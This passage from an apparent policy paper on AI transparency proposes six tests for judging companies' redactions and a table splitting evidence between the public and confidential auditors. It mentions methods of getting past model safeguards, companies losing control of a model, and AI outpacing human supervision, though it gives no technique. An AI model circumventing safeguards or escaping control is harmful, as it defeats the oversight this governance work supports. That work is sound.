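Misuse is the most serious risk of disclosure. Ananny and Crawford mention that Leonardo da Vinci refused to publish details of his submarine designs because he expected people to use them for murder. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, describes a similar problem with model cards. If the cards list each model's safeguards, responsible users can find the well-protected models, but offenders can find the poorly protected ones. Offenders can also find weak models by trying them, which a school or a regulator mostly can't do. Keeping unprotected models off the market is therefore a better answer than hiding which safeguards each model has. But a working method for getting past a safeguard should stay secret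 at least until the company has fixed the flaw.

The risk of theft justifies hiding model weights and security arrangements, which the public rarely needs to see. Privacy justifies hiding individual conversations, but it justifies hiding totals only when they are small enough to identify someone. Competition is the reason most open to abuse. It can justify hiding a training method while the method gives the company an advantage, but a company can't fairly keep an advantage that depends on customers not knowing about a danger.

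Companies also have reasons for redacting that they are less likely to give, such as embarrassment and the fear of lawsuits. Outsiders can't see which reason explains a redaction, so they need rules for judging the redaction itself. Governments have faced this problem for decades. The US Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies, not to companies, and it exempts trade secrets, but several of its rules would work well for AI companies. Together with existing practice in AI and computer security, these rules suggest six tests for a redaction.

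1. **Is there a specific harm?** Since 2016, American agencies have generally had to foresee a harm from releasing a document before they withhold it. "Commercially sensitive" would not be enough on its own.
2. **Is the cut as small as possible?** Agencies must release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secret part.
3. **Can readers see it?** Agencies normally have to mark how much they removed and on what grounds. The state AI laws ask companies for something similar.
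4. **Does it affect the conclusion?** Someone who has read the original should say so, as METR did about its own redacted report.
5. **When does it end?** A redaction could lapse, or come up for review, on a stated date, like the deadlines that security researchers set before they publish a flaw.
6. **Who can overrule it?** A judge can read a withheld government document in private and order its release. AI companies mostly judge their own redactions.

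Even the label on a redaction can reveal sensitive information. Attackers who read "Removed: a method of getting past the biology filter" would learn that such a method exists. In such cases, the company could show the label only to the auditor, who could tell the public whether the redaction was fair.

### Five questions the public might ask

Suppose children have two million conversations a day with a chatbot, and it says something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000. The company can truthfully advertise that 99.99% of these conversations are safe. Parents should also be told that 200 a day are harmful. Nobody should publish those conversations, but an auditor could read them and report how bad they were and whether the company had known about them.

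The table divides the evidence for this question and four others in the same way. In every case, the auditor must also be free to say what it asked for and did not get.

| Question | What must be public | What an auditor may see in confidence | What the auditor must be free to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this model safe for children? | The ages it is meant for; rates of harmful answers and of needless refusals; how often age checks fail | Real conversations with names removed; filter settings; complaints | How often the protections fail, for which ages, and whether the company fixed problems it knew about |
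| Could it help someone make a biological weapon? | The company's judgement, for novices and for experts; which versions it covers; who tested them; whether the safeguards cover everyone with access | Test questions and answers; known ways past the safeguards | Whether the evidence supports the judgement, and whether the safeguards are strong enough for release |
| What happens to my conversations? | What the company keeps and for how long; who can read it; whether it trains models on it | Records of staff access and deletions; contracts with outside firms | Whether the company does what its policy says, and how many people any breach affected |
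| Has the company lost control of a model? | The date and nature of each serious incident; who found it; how the company searched for others; what it changed | Full transcripts; victims' names; flaws nobody has fixed yet; staff accounts | Whether the public account is complete, and whether the company knew earlier than it said |
| Is AI speeding up the company's research too much for people to supervise? | An estimate with its range, and what it is measured against; the company's own danger threshold | Research methods; computing budgets; unreleased models | Its own estimate, whether the company may have crossed the threshold, and how far the answer rests on hidden evidence |
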